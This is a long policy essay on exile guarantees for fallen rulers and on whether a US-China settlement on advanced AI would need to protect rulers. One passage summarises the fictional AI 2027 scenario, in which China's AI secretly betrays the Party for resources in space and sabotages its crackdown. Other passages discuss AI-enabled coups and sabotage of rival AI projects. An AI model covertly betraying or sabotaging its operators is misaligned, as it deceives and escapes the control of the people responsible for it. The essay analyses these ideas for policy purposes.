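Saddam Hussein received a much worse offer from the United States, which had already told him that disarmament would not be enough. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to overthrow him, whatever he disclosed. Pauly quotes Saddam telling his advisers late that year that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". By then Saddam had stopped cooperating with inspectors.

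Iraq let inspectors back in after a new Security Council resolution in November 2002, a concession that Pauly admits his theory does not explain. On 1 March 2003 the United Arab Emirates suggested to an Arab summit that Saddam should leave in return for immunity, but the other governments would not discuss it. On 17 March President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq.

Leaving would not have prevented the invasion. That month, according to Pauly, Bush said privately that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway". Bush also did not intend to protect him abroad. According to a record later published by the Spanish newspaper *El País*, Spain's prime minister, José María Aznar, asked Bush at a meeting in February whether exile would come with a guarantee, and Bush said it would not. Saddam therefore had no reason to accept the offer, though he might have refused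 a sincere one too, since he had survived one war with the United States and doubted that the Americans would march to Baghdad. After his capture, the Iraqi authorities tried him and hanged him in December 2006.

### Charles Taylor in Nigeria

Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted exile in Nigeria, which later gave him up. In June 2003, as Liberian rebels closed in on his capital, Monrovia, a UN-backed court in Sierra Leone revealed that it had charged him with crimes committed by rebels he supported there. He resigned that August and moved to Nigeria, whose president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said he would not hand Taylor to an international court.

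The promise lasted less than three years. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) describes how human rights groups and Western governments pressed Nigeria to surrender Taylor, though some of those governments had helped arrange his exile. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria acted. Obasanjo had said he would consider a request from an elected Liberian government, and Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, gave him a way to back down by asking for Taylor in March 2006. Taylor fled his villa, but Nigerian police caught him near the border with Cameroon, and the court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

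Krcmaric's explanation is that a fallen ruler has little to offer his host. Taylor needed Nigeria's protection for the rest of his life, but Nigeria had already got what it wanted when he left Monrovia. Even modest pressure could then make protecting him more trouble than it was worth. Assad's asylum is more secure than Taylor's was because Russia is harder to pressure, but the commitment problem is the same.

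### Maduro's week

Nicolás Maduro tried to settle his legal position before leaving. He spoke to Trump by telephone on 21 November 2025, while American forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and Trump was threatening strikes on land. Reuters' *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader* (2025) draws on four sources briefed on the call. A longer version, in StratNews Global's *Maduro Runs Out of Options After Failed Trump Call*, lists what Maduro wanted:

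- full legal amnesty for himself and his family, with an end to sanctions on them and to his case at the ICC
- an end to sanctions on more than 100 Venezuelan officials
- an interim government under his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, until new elections

Trump refused most of this and told Maduro he had a week to leave with his family for any destination he chose. The *Miami Herald*, as summarised by Allen (2025) in *Trump Gives Maduro Opportunity to Leave Venezuela Safely, According to Report*, described a slightly narrower offer of safe passage for Maduro, his wife, Cilia Flores, and his son if Maduro resigned. The week ran out on 28 November. Maduro publicly called the conversation "respectful and cordial" and stayed in Venezuela.

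The offer covered only Maduro's journey. He would have arrived abroad with American drug charges still pending and no defence against the pressure that had undone Taylor. Trump could have solved part of this problem by pardoning him for past federal crimes. A pardon binds later presidents, unlike almost anything else an American president can promise a foreign ruler. Within days of the deadline, Trump pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras whom an American court had convicted of drug trafficking. Trump had no such power over the ICC, which the United States has never joined. The Security Council can suspend the court's cases, but only for a year at a time.

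Before dawn on 3 January 2026, American special forces raided Caracas under cover of air strikes, seized Maduro and Flores, and took them to New York. Both pleaded not guilty. A judge has scheduled their trial for 2027, according to Law360's *Maduro Gets 2027 Trial Date, Plans To Challenge Indictment*.

Maduro now claims the immunity that international law gives a head of state, ABC News reports in *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims* (2026). American prosecutors answer that Washington stopped recognising him as president in 2019, according to Estrada (2026), in *Nicolás Maduro no tiene inmunidad, sostiene Estados Unidos ante la justicia*. Their second argument, which would have been harder for him to foresee, concerns Rodríguez, the successor he proposed to Trump, who took over after the raid. Her government has claimed immunity for her but never for him, according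 to Confirmado's *EEUU rechazó que Nicolás Maduro tenga inmunidad y dijo que Venezuela no* (2026). On 1 December prosecutors were still citing that silence as a reason to reject his claim, Prado (2026) reports in *Fiscalía de NY usa silencio del "Rodrigato" para pedir que se rechace*. Choosing a loyal successor had looked like protection for Maduro, but Rodríguez now has to maintain relations with the United States.

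### When a ruler will leave

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans model how a leader's prospects after office affect his willingness to make peace. He concedes more readily when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on his hold on power, and when losing power would do him little harm. They find that the model helps predict which kinds of autocracy go to war. It may also help explain why democracies rarely fight one another, since their leaders can usually expect a safe retirement.

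The same reasoning applies to exile. For illustration, let a ruler value staying in power at 1, safe exile at 0.6, and prison or death at 0. If he fights on, he keeps power with probability p and otherwise ends up dead or in prison. If he leaves, his host betrays him with probability h. He goes only if

0.6(1 − h) ≥ p

A ruler with a 20% chance of staying in power can accept a risk of betrayal of up to two in three. At 40%, the limit falls to one in three. Above 60%, he refuses exile even if there is no risk of betrayal. Offers of exile therefore work best on rulers who are nearly beaten, as Taylor and Assad were. They are of little use for getting weapons from a ruler whose weapons keep him secure, such as Kim Jong Un, who would have to be close to losing power before he would consider exile.

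### Exile before and after 1998

Krcmaric argues that the risk of betrayal rose sharply in October 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, at the request of a Spanish judge. This was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. He compared 5,257 leader-years (one leader in office for all or part of one year) from 1960 to 1997 with 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. He counted a ruler as culpable if state forces had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group while that ruler was in office.

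Before 1998, culpable rulers went into exile about as often as others. Afterwards they were about seven times less likely to do so, or six times in the published version, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018). The rate for other rulers hardly changed. Civil wars also lasted longer under culpable rulers after 1998. Krcmaric's estimate, based on 94 pairs of a government and a rebel group, implies that such a war was about half as likely to end at any given moment.

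The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Few rulers flee in any one year, and the standard error Krcmaric reports for exile is consistent with odds anywhere from about a third lower to 98% lower. The end of the Cold War might also have made exile harder to find, because the superpowers had less reason to shelter old clients. Krcmaric checked this by examining only 1989 to 1997 and found no difference between culpable and other rulers, but so short a period might not reveal one.

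The theory is weakest on hosts' incentives. Krcmaric notes that an earlier model by Michael Gilligan predicted that the ICC would not keep brutal rulers in power longer, and attributes their disagreement to Gilligan's assumption that a host loses nothing by sheltering such rulers. Taylor's case supports Krcmaric, but Assad's suggests that who is right depends on the host. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), Krcmaric named Assad among the rulers who preferred clinging to power to retiring abroad. Six years later, Assad went into exile in one of the few countries that Western governments could not pressure into giving him up.

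### Constitutions that protect old rulers

A dictator can also try to make himself safe at home. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, and counted a dictator as punished if he faced exile, prison or death within a year of losing office. The new democracy punished the last dictator in five of the 54 cases (9%) where it kept a constitution written under the dictatorship, and in 14 of the other 59 (24%).

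Such constitutions give the old elite ways to block its enemies. Pinochet's constitution reserved Senate seats for his allies, favoured the right in elections and let the army choose its own commanders. The army knew which rules to defend, and anyone who wanted to punish him first had to assemble a large coalition.

A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may be strong enough to protect himself without one. Albertus and Menaldo try to separate the constitution's effect from the dictator's own strength by using measures of state capacity and legislative strength before the transition. But those might affect a dictator's fate in other ways, so the two effects may still be confused. They also count only punishment within a year of leaving office. Pinochet counts as unpunished because he was free a year after leaving the presidency in 1990, although he spent more than 16 months under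 arrest in Britain from 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, whom Chile's constitution could not bind.

Albertus and Menaldo also treat exile as a punishment, whereas Krcmaric treats it as an escape. Exile is a punishment for a dictator who can stay home with his army's support, but a way to survive for one whom rebels are about to overthrow.

### Peace or justice

The case for letting a guilty ruler go is that other people suffer while he stays in power. The Broker's *Today's dictators off to university or off to jail*, written about Qaddafi, argues that ending the violence as fast as possible should take priority over trying a few individuals. In Liberia, for example, the government and rebels signed a peace agreement a week after Taylor left on 11 August 2003. The rebels had been shelling Monrovia, and people there had more urgent needs than a trial. The argument is stronger still for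 a ruler who might use weapons of mass destruction as he falls.

Those who put justice first reply that foreign governments are giving away justice that is owed to the victims. The people in Sierra Leone who lost hands to Taylor's allies had not agreed to let him live in a villa in exile. Those critics also worry that later rulers will learn that they can kill thousands and still retire safely. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), Krcmaric finds that leaders were about five times less likely to begin mass atrocities after 1998, when they had more reason to fear arrest. *I'll Be Back?*, by Abel Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric, presents evidence that even from exile, rulers can stir up conflict in the countries they left.

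Supporters of exile can answer that deterrence comes too late for a ruler who has already committed his crimes, and that the threat of a trial then only gives him a reason to keep fighting. But if governments exempt every guilty ruler who becomes dangerous enough, later rulers will have no reason to fear a trial. Krcmaric therefore regards longer wars and fewer atrocities as effects of the same threat. According to a review of his later book in The Foreign Service Journal (2021), wars can be expected to last longer but may be less violent. Nobody has shown convincingly whether fewer atrocities save more lives than are lost in longer wars.

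Both sides also tend to assume that the country will be better off once the ruler has gone. Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) asked what guarantee Libyans had that the rebels would not commit atrocities of their own. This concern is fair and counts equally against exile and arrest.

In Taylor's case the war ended and he still went to prison, but breaking a promise of exile works only while rulers believe such promises, and each broken promise makes the next harder to believe. Governments that expect to need exile again would do better to promise less and keep their word. A ruler whose main offence is a weapons programme could receive immunity for that alone, and Krcmaric's figures suggest that rulers without mass killings on their record can still retire abroad safely. Such immunity would have done little for Saddam, Qaddafi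 or Assad, who had much more than weapons to answer for.

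## Whether an AI settlement must protect rulers

Most of the rulers in the earlier cases wanted to know what would happen to them after they gave something up. Advanced AI might make that question less pressing if it creates so much wealth that everyone does better with a secure share than by gambling on dominance. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued this in a 2018 talk and developed the argument in a 2024 essay, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

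### Drexler's argument from abundance

Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up much poorer than it began. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party left with 10% is still 200 times richer than before. Drexler also assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same value.

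Now suppose one party can gamble on getting 90%, and a failed attempt leaves it where it started. When resources grow by half, it needs a 41% chance of success to prefer the gamble to an equal share. When they grow a thousandfold, it needs 92%. But if it still receives 10% of the new wealth after failing, the required chance is 73% in both cases. Abundance therefore discourages gambling only if failure deprives the gambler of most of the new wealth. Drexler expects failure to do so, because an attempt to take everything provokes resistance and perhaps war.

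Drexler applies the idea to great powers in his May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*. In his example, each side gets 95 points if both seek a stable defence. If one side achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. A state assured of 95 points should therefore try for domination only if it is more than 97.5% sure of winning. Drexler blames the arms race on mistrust, institutional habit and a failure to see that advanced AI could make defence secure. He says little about leaders who understand all this and still prefer to race.

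### What abundance cannot buy a ruler

Drexler expects cooperation partly because people can have enough of some things, but this may make a ruler less likely to cooperate. A ruler already has palaces, aircraft and the best doctors in his country, so more wealth adds little to his life, while power over other people is as scarce as ever. Drexler concedes that the value people place on such power "remains problematic". In a note to the later essay, he admits that his payoffs may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

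Some benefits of AI, such as a longer life, would still tempt a ruler who already has wealth and power. In September 2025, a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. A longer life is worth much less in prison, however, and a settlement that enriches a country can still bring down its ruler. Germany and Japan grew rich after 1945, but the victors hanged several of their wartime leaders.

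Drexler considered status in his talk, imagining a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships while the world's poorest people own only orbital spacecraft. He said that preserving everyone's relative position while also reducing oppression would be harder. A dictator's position depends on oppression, so in his case the two aims conflict.

### Two states and a biased ruler

Take two states, A and B, with Drexler's payoffs. Compared with a settlement, a race offers A five points more if it wins and 195 fewer if it loses. Let p be the ruler's chance of winning and b his political bias, his share of a conflict's gains divided by his share of what it puts at risk. He prefers to race when

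5bp > 195(1 − p)

At even odds, the ruler's bias would have to exceed 39, which is implausibly high. If he is 90% sure of winning, a bias of 4.4 is enough, and at 95% a bias of 2.1 is enough. So in this example, a strong personal interest in victory is dangerous mainly when the ruler is also confident of winning.

Suppose A's ruler has a bias of 6 and gives himself a 90% chance of winning a race. He would race, but B could stop him with a payment to A of just over 1.25 points, because the ruler takes the same large share of a payment as of the spoils. If B's leader is unbiased and agrees about the odds, he expects to score −80 in a race and would rather pay. But if B's leader also has a bias of 6 and gives himself a 90% chance, each leader demands payment for restraint, and no transfer satisfies both.

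Fear of losing office is harder to buy off. Set the ruler's bias back to 1, and suppose that he regards a fall from power as no better than losing the race, at −100. If r is the chance that a settlement brings him down, the settlement is worth 95 − 195r to him. A race is worth 200p − 100, assuming that the winner stays in office. He races when

p > 0.975(1 − r)

| Chance that the settlement costs him his office | Chance of winning above which he races |
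|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 49% |

A ruler who thinks a settlement is as likely as not to end his rule will race for AI if he has an even chance of winning, no matter how rich the settlement would make his country.

### What the draft treaties promise

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group which believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3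 took. They would supervise smaller runs above 10²² and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites. People could keep using existing models.

The draft offers states quite a lot. The United States and China would at first hold the only two seats on its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions. Each country's inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in the other. Members could buy and make AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally get none. A Chinese leader would gain formal equality with Washington, which has some value to him personally. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead.

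Neither these articles nor MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of them includes a promise to keep any government in power. The closest provision is in Article XII, which allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that appear to be working towards superintelligence. They may not use such action as "a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction" or wider military aims. A ruler in Qaddafi's position would value that limit, but it covers only operations carried out in the treaty's name. The article also forbids retaliation against measured strikes. The Executive Council would review each strike, but it decides by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could presumably block a finding against itself.

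The draft does promise personal safety to whistleblowers, including public officials, by requiring members to offer them and their families asylum. This makes sense for detecting violations, but the ruler of a secretive state could see it as an invitation to his own officials to defect.

Leaving would also be hard, because a government must give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that other members may still strike it if it works towards superintelligence. A ruler who left because he felt betrayed would therefore lose the latent capability that enforces the bargain in Spaniel's model.

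*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) relies on threats instead of a treaty. In it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres. They want to prevent a "strategic monopoly", similar to what others call a decisive strategic advantage: a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Their argument concerns the survival of states. A ruler benefits only because a foreign power without such a lead would find it harder to remove him. They do not promise to protect regimes, and they warn that AI surveillance could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

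Benefit-sharing schemes come closer to Drexler's idea. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under other schemes, a government that builds safe and highly profitable AI would share the proceeds with its treaty partners. These plans are meant to benefit humanity or member states, and whether they help a ruler depends on who hands out the money. He can pay his soldiers with money that passes through his treasury, but citizens who receive it directly need him less.

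### *A Narrow Path* and one-party rule

A treaty can also threaten a ruler through the institutions it requires at home. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a twenty-year halt to the most powerful models. National regulators, independent of politicians, would enforce the halt and could shut down projects, prosecute staff and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies and auction their assets.

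In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in bursts, when the leadership wants results. Local officials have reason to ignore violations because their careers depend on growth and investment. When the central government tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until it sent its own inspectors. Local officials could similarly protect an AI company that brings their province money and prestige. A laboratory might also train several models below the legal limit and then combine them. Once China can make enough advanced chips, its leaders will lose less by abandoning the treaty.

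A more realistic treaty would require regulators to be competent and open to inspection, but not necessarily independent. China's civil nuclear industry works roughly this way, where international inspectors operate alongside agencies inside Party-led ministries. Beijing could also send central inspection teams or use the Party committees already inside technology companies.

Such changes would probably make the treaty easier for China's leaders to accept, since an agency that could dissolve a national champion without asking them would be a rival centre of power. The changes would also tighten the Party's grip on the AI industry. A settlement could therefore strengthen the regime even if nobody promised to protect it.

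### The fall of the Party in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives a Chinese leader something specific to fear. In it, the American and Chinese governments fail to make a deal in December 2027. Engineers have worked on ways to enforce one, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. Two months later, the American president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose".

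In the story's "slowdown" ending, which turns out well for most people, the two countries agree on a peace treaty in 2028. But China's most advanced AI does not share the Party's goals and has secretly betrayed it in return for resources in space. Around 2030, protesters across China demand democracy. The Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, leads to free elections.

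The AI 2027 scenario is fiction by American writers, but it describes a settlement under which the Chinese state survives, its people prosper and its rulers lose everything. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, the scenario's website was accessible in China without special software, but Chinese-language reports on it left out the coup and the AI's betrayal. The omission suggests at least that editors knew the subject was sensitive.

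An American promise not to invade would have been useless to the Party in this story, and even a promise not to interfere might not have helped, because the plot used the Party's own machines. The story also gives the Party a strong reason to slow down, since its leaders lost power partly because they had hurried to build an AI they could not control.

### Elected leaders

An elected leader usually has less to lose by leaving power than an autocrat does, but he still cares about staying in office, his legacy and his legal safety. A president who signs away a lead in AI may have to defend the decision against rivals who call it surrender, though voters could also reward him for it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, most of the American public has come to want AI development stopped by the time of the 2028 primaries, and the vice president campaigns on having prevented a dangerous superintelligence.

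Foreign governments can help a leader win an election, for example by timing a summit or buying goods from states he needs to win. In *The Room Where It Happened* (2020), John Bolton wrote that Trump asked Xi in June 2019 to buy more American farm products to improve Trump's chances of re-election. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative at the time, denied it. If Bolton's account is true, Trump sought a private benefit during a negotiation between governments. Trump cannot run again in 2028, but Xi could still affect his legacy and perhaps his party's prospects.

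A foreign government can do little to protect a ruler from prosecution at home. Beijing cannot pardon an American president, and presidents have less need of a pardon since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts. Leaders who expect to be prosecuted after leaving office have a stronger reason to stay in power, whatever the terms of a treaty.

AI could also give an elected leader a dictator's interests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A leader normally needs soldiers and officials to carry out a coup, and some of them will refuse. If he could replace them with systems loyal only to him, winning the AI race might let him stay in office for life. His political bias would then be much higher than one would expect from his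 country's constitution.

### The case for private guarantees

The argument for guarantees is that rulers themselves decide whether to accept restraint. Qaddafi and Iran's leaders put their own safety near the top of their demands, and there is little reason to expect Xi to care less about the Party's survival in negotiations over AI.

AI could also make it much easier to overthrow a government without invading. One of the systems in *AI 2027* can run influence campaigns that are cheaper and harder to trace than any the CIA could run. A pledge not to invade, like Kennedy's over Cuba, would cover very little of this danger.

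The United States has already assured China verbally that it does not seek to transform the Chinese political system. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said so in May 2022, and by the Chinese account President Biden told Xi the same that November. But Blinken's predecessor, Mike Pompeo, had called in July 2020 for the free world to change China. A Chinese leader who had heard both secretaries could reasonably want a firmer guarantee before giving up the chance to build the world's most powerful technology.

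Drexler hopes that a state can press its rival into a deal that benefits both. He prefers warnings about the dangers of the race to threats of punishment. This avoids part of Pauly's assurance dilemma, because a danger that comes from the race ends when the race does. But he also expects the pressure to match what some officials in the rival government want. A nervous ruler might take that as evidence that foreigners are building a faction against him.

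### Shared danger and deterrence

MIRI responds that rogue superhuman machines would kill a ruler along with everyone else, so building them is in nobody's interest. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they think world leaders would find the political will for a halt if those leaders understood the risk.

The two-state example shows how much work this argument can do. Let x be the chance that racing leads to a catastrophe which the ruler ranks with losing. He now races only when

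p > 0.975(1 − r)/(1 − x)

If a ruler thinks racing is as likely to kill him as settling is to bring him down, say 10% each, the two risks cancel out and he again needs to be 97.5% sure of winning before he will race. If he puts the risk of losing office at 40% and the risk of catastrophe still at 10%, he will race when he is more than 65% sure of winning. Shared danger therefore replaces a guarantee only for a ruler who thinks the two risks are about equal. Few rulers seem likely to believe that today, though a serious accident could change their minds quickly.

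Under the deterrence arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a ruler doesn't need to trust an American promise, because he can wreck an American AI project before it gives Washington the power to remove him. Kim Jong Un similarly relies on his own weapons. Deterrence works only if the ruler notices the project in time and can reach it. Being able to destroy American data centres also doesn't protect a ruler whose main fear is his own people.

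### Dictatorship without end

A promise to leave a dictator in place always has victims who did not agree to it. Until now they could expect him to die eventually, or hope that his officers would turn on him. AI might remove the hope of a revolt, because an army and police force of machines would fire on a crowd when ordered. His death might also bring less relief, because an AI system could go on enforcing his wishes.

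For example, a regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has an even chance of falling within about 23 years. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, that period grows to nearly 700 years. On those numbers, guaranteeing a regime's survival could take away many times more human freedom than Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba did. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* treats preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives as a key way to keep humanity's options open. Someone who accepts that view should regard a permanent guarantee to a dictator as a disaster, even if it makes the next decade safer.

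Supporters of a settlement can reply that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty's monitoring could help authoritarian governments, but argue that an uncontrolled race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A treaty that stops a dictator from getting such a system also stops him from using it to make his rule permanent. This reply is persuasive about future systems but weaker about present-day surveillance, which MIRI's draft would leave in place.

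Whether a guarantee is acceptable also depends on what the guarantor promises. If the United States promised not to overthrow the Chinese government by force or AI-run subversion, Chinese citizens could still change their government themselves. But the United States would become an accomplice if it promised to help the Party against a revolt or supplied AI for its police. A promise not to overthrow a government answers many of a ruler's fears at a moral cost that seems bearable, provided that the same settlement keeps both sides from building the tools of permanent rule. Democratic leaders should get the same protection and no more. Foreign governments can promise to stay out of their elections, but nobody should guarantee that they win.

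### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments have so far agreed on much less than this. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is close to an early stage of MIRI's suggested path, in which officials set up secure communication lines before negotiating limits on training.

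Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. In November 2024, the White House did put in writing an agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

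None of these reported commitments limits the training of AI models or rules out using AI to undermine the other side's government. They also offer Trump and Xi nothing personally beyond the prestige of a summit. Both men can easily endorse "human control" because the phrase doesn't specify which humans will have it, and each can assume he will be one of them in his own country.

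## Whether promises of restraint about advanced AI can be believed

An American president could promise today not to use AI against the Chinese government, but the promise would matter most later, if the United States had AI that nobody else could resist. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could make such a promise believable in advance. They use "trampling" to mean exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They are concerned with American safety, because a government that expects to be trampled may attack first.

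Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a government would risk war over a rival's pursuit of superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But a government might take that risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

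### Why the promise is hard to believe

Suppose an aggressive American government would gain V by trampling a rival and suffer a penalty m for breaking its promise not to. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. A decisive advantage could make V enormous and shrink m, since few states would still be strong enough to impose a penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem.

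Their other obstacle is type shift, meaning that American intentions may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or a restrained one may grow ambitious once domination looks possible. Let p be the chance of such a change, c the cost to the rival of a preventive war, and L its loss if the United States tramples it. The rival holds back only if

p ≤ c/L

If being trampled is ten times as bad for a state as war, a chance of trampling above 10% is enough to make it attack. This assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise. A penalty larger than V would restrain even an aggressive government, so a change of intentions matters only when the penalty is too small.

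The limit also depends on whose losses count. A nuclear war might harm China almost as much as American domination would, so China as a country should tolerate a high p. A ruler who expects to survive the war in a bunker, but to die in prison if the Americans win, would tolerate only a much lower p. Sabotage by cyberattack does the attacker little harm, so a promise strong enough to prevent a war might not prevent sabotage.

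Patell and Guest think real rivals would be easier to reassure, because they would not be sure trampling was coming. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it. The overall chance of trampling is 10%. If the rival would attack at anything above 8%, a promise that lowers the last figure from 40% to 30% would prevent the attack, because it cuts the overall chance to 7.5%. The promise also needs to hold only until the rival catches up.

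### Public pledges and money spent

The simplest assurance is a public pledge, which is credible if breaking it would be embarrassing or damaging. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Foreign governments usually punish a breach in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need to deal with them. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government can therefore make the same pledge as a restrained one, wait, and break it. The pledge reveals a government's intentions only in the unusual case where the penalty is very large and an aggressive government would rather fight at once than leave an advantage unused.

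Spending money to prove good faith is even less effective. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20 and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive government. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 120, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. So a rival learns nothing from any sum a restrained government would spend. Paying in instalments fails for the same reason if the payments are due whether or not the government keeps its promise.

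Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over the use of force. A new law could make a breach more embarrassing, but presidents have found ways around existing laws. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who acts without Congress to end hostilities within 60 days, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities". A reform bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations lasting more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons could be over sooner and might not involve any soldiers.

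The rules on covert action matter more to a ruler who fears subversion. A president must normally notify the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight members, and he can also delay telling Congress at all if he later explains why. Patell and Guest propose closing these gaps. That would make a secret campaign against a foreign government harder to start, though the ruler would depend on members of Congress to object on his behalf.

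### Power, reputation and belief

If pledges depend on reputation, it matters how much a good record helps a powerful state. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans surveyed in March 2018. Each respondent advised the United States in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that Washington recognise China's claim to islands that Japan administers, threatening to put pressure on American forces in the region if Washington refused and promising peaceful relations if it agreed.

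The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged whether China would carry out its threat, whether it would leave American forces alone after a concession, and how firmly the United States should resist.

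| | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in its assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Respondents thus found a stronger China's threat more credible but its assurance less so, as Pauly's assurance dilemma predicts. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. It helped about as much when China was strong as when it was weak.

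The effects are modest, with knowledge of China's record explaining only about 2% of the variation in how far people believed the assurance. The respondents were also ordinary citizens of a country that China could not conquer, and none of them stood to lose power or go to prison. A ruler with more at stake might give a good record less weight or study it more closely.

Overall, greater power still helped China get its way, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues point out that this could reverse where the threat is already fully credible, since more power would then mostly add to the target's fear. A decisive advantage in AI would be such a case. A good reputation might not offset that fear. It reassures others partly because a state wants to keep it for future bargains, and a dominant state would need fewer of those.

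The United States would start with a poor record. It withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, helped to overthrow Qaddafi, and abandoned its 2026 promise not to attack Iran about three weeks after making it.

### Assets in escrow

A guarantor could instead deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it broke the promise. A deposit has an advantage over money already spent because the guarantor gets it back only by keeping the promise. It also doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being angry enough to punish a breach. Patell and Guest consider deposits one of the more promising costly signals, if the deposit is worth more than what the guarantor would gain by breaking the promise.

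Rapid growth would make it difficult to keep a deposit large enough to deter a broken promise. Suppose the United States deposits 3% of its annual output, about $900 billion for an economy of $30 trillion. If AI then makes the economy grow by 30% a year, output will be almost 14 times larger after ten years, and the deposit will equal about 0.2% of it. Losing the deposit would then be almost no penalty by the time the United States could gain an advantage from breaking its promise.

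The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, but each payment would be a new decision for whoever was president. It could deposit shares in AI companies, whose value might grow with the economy, but an American government bent on domination could cancel shares in companies based in the United States. Patell and Guest suggest depositing objects that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

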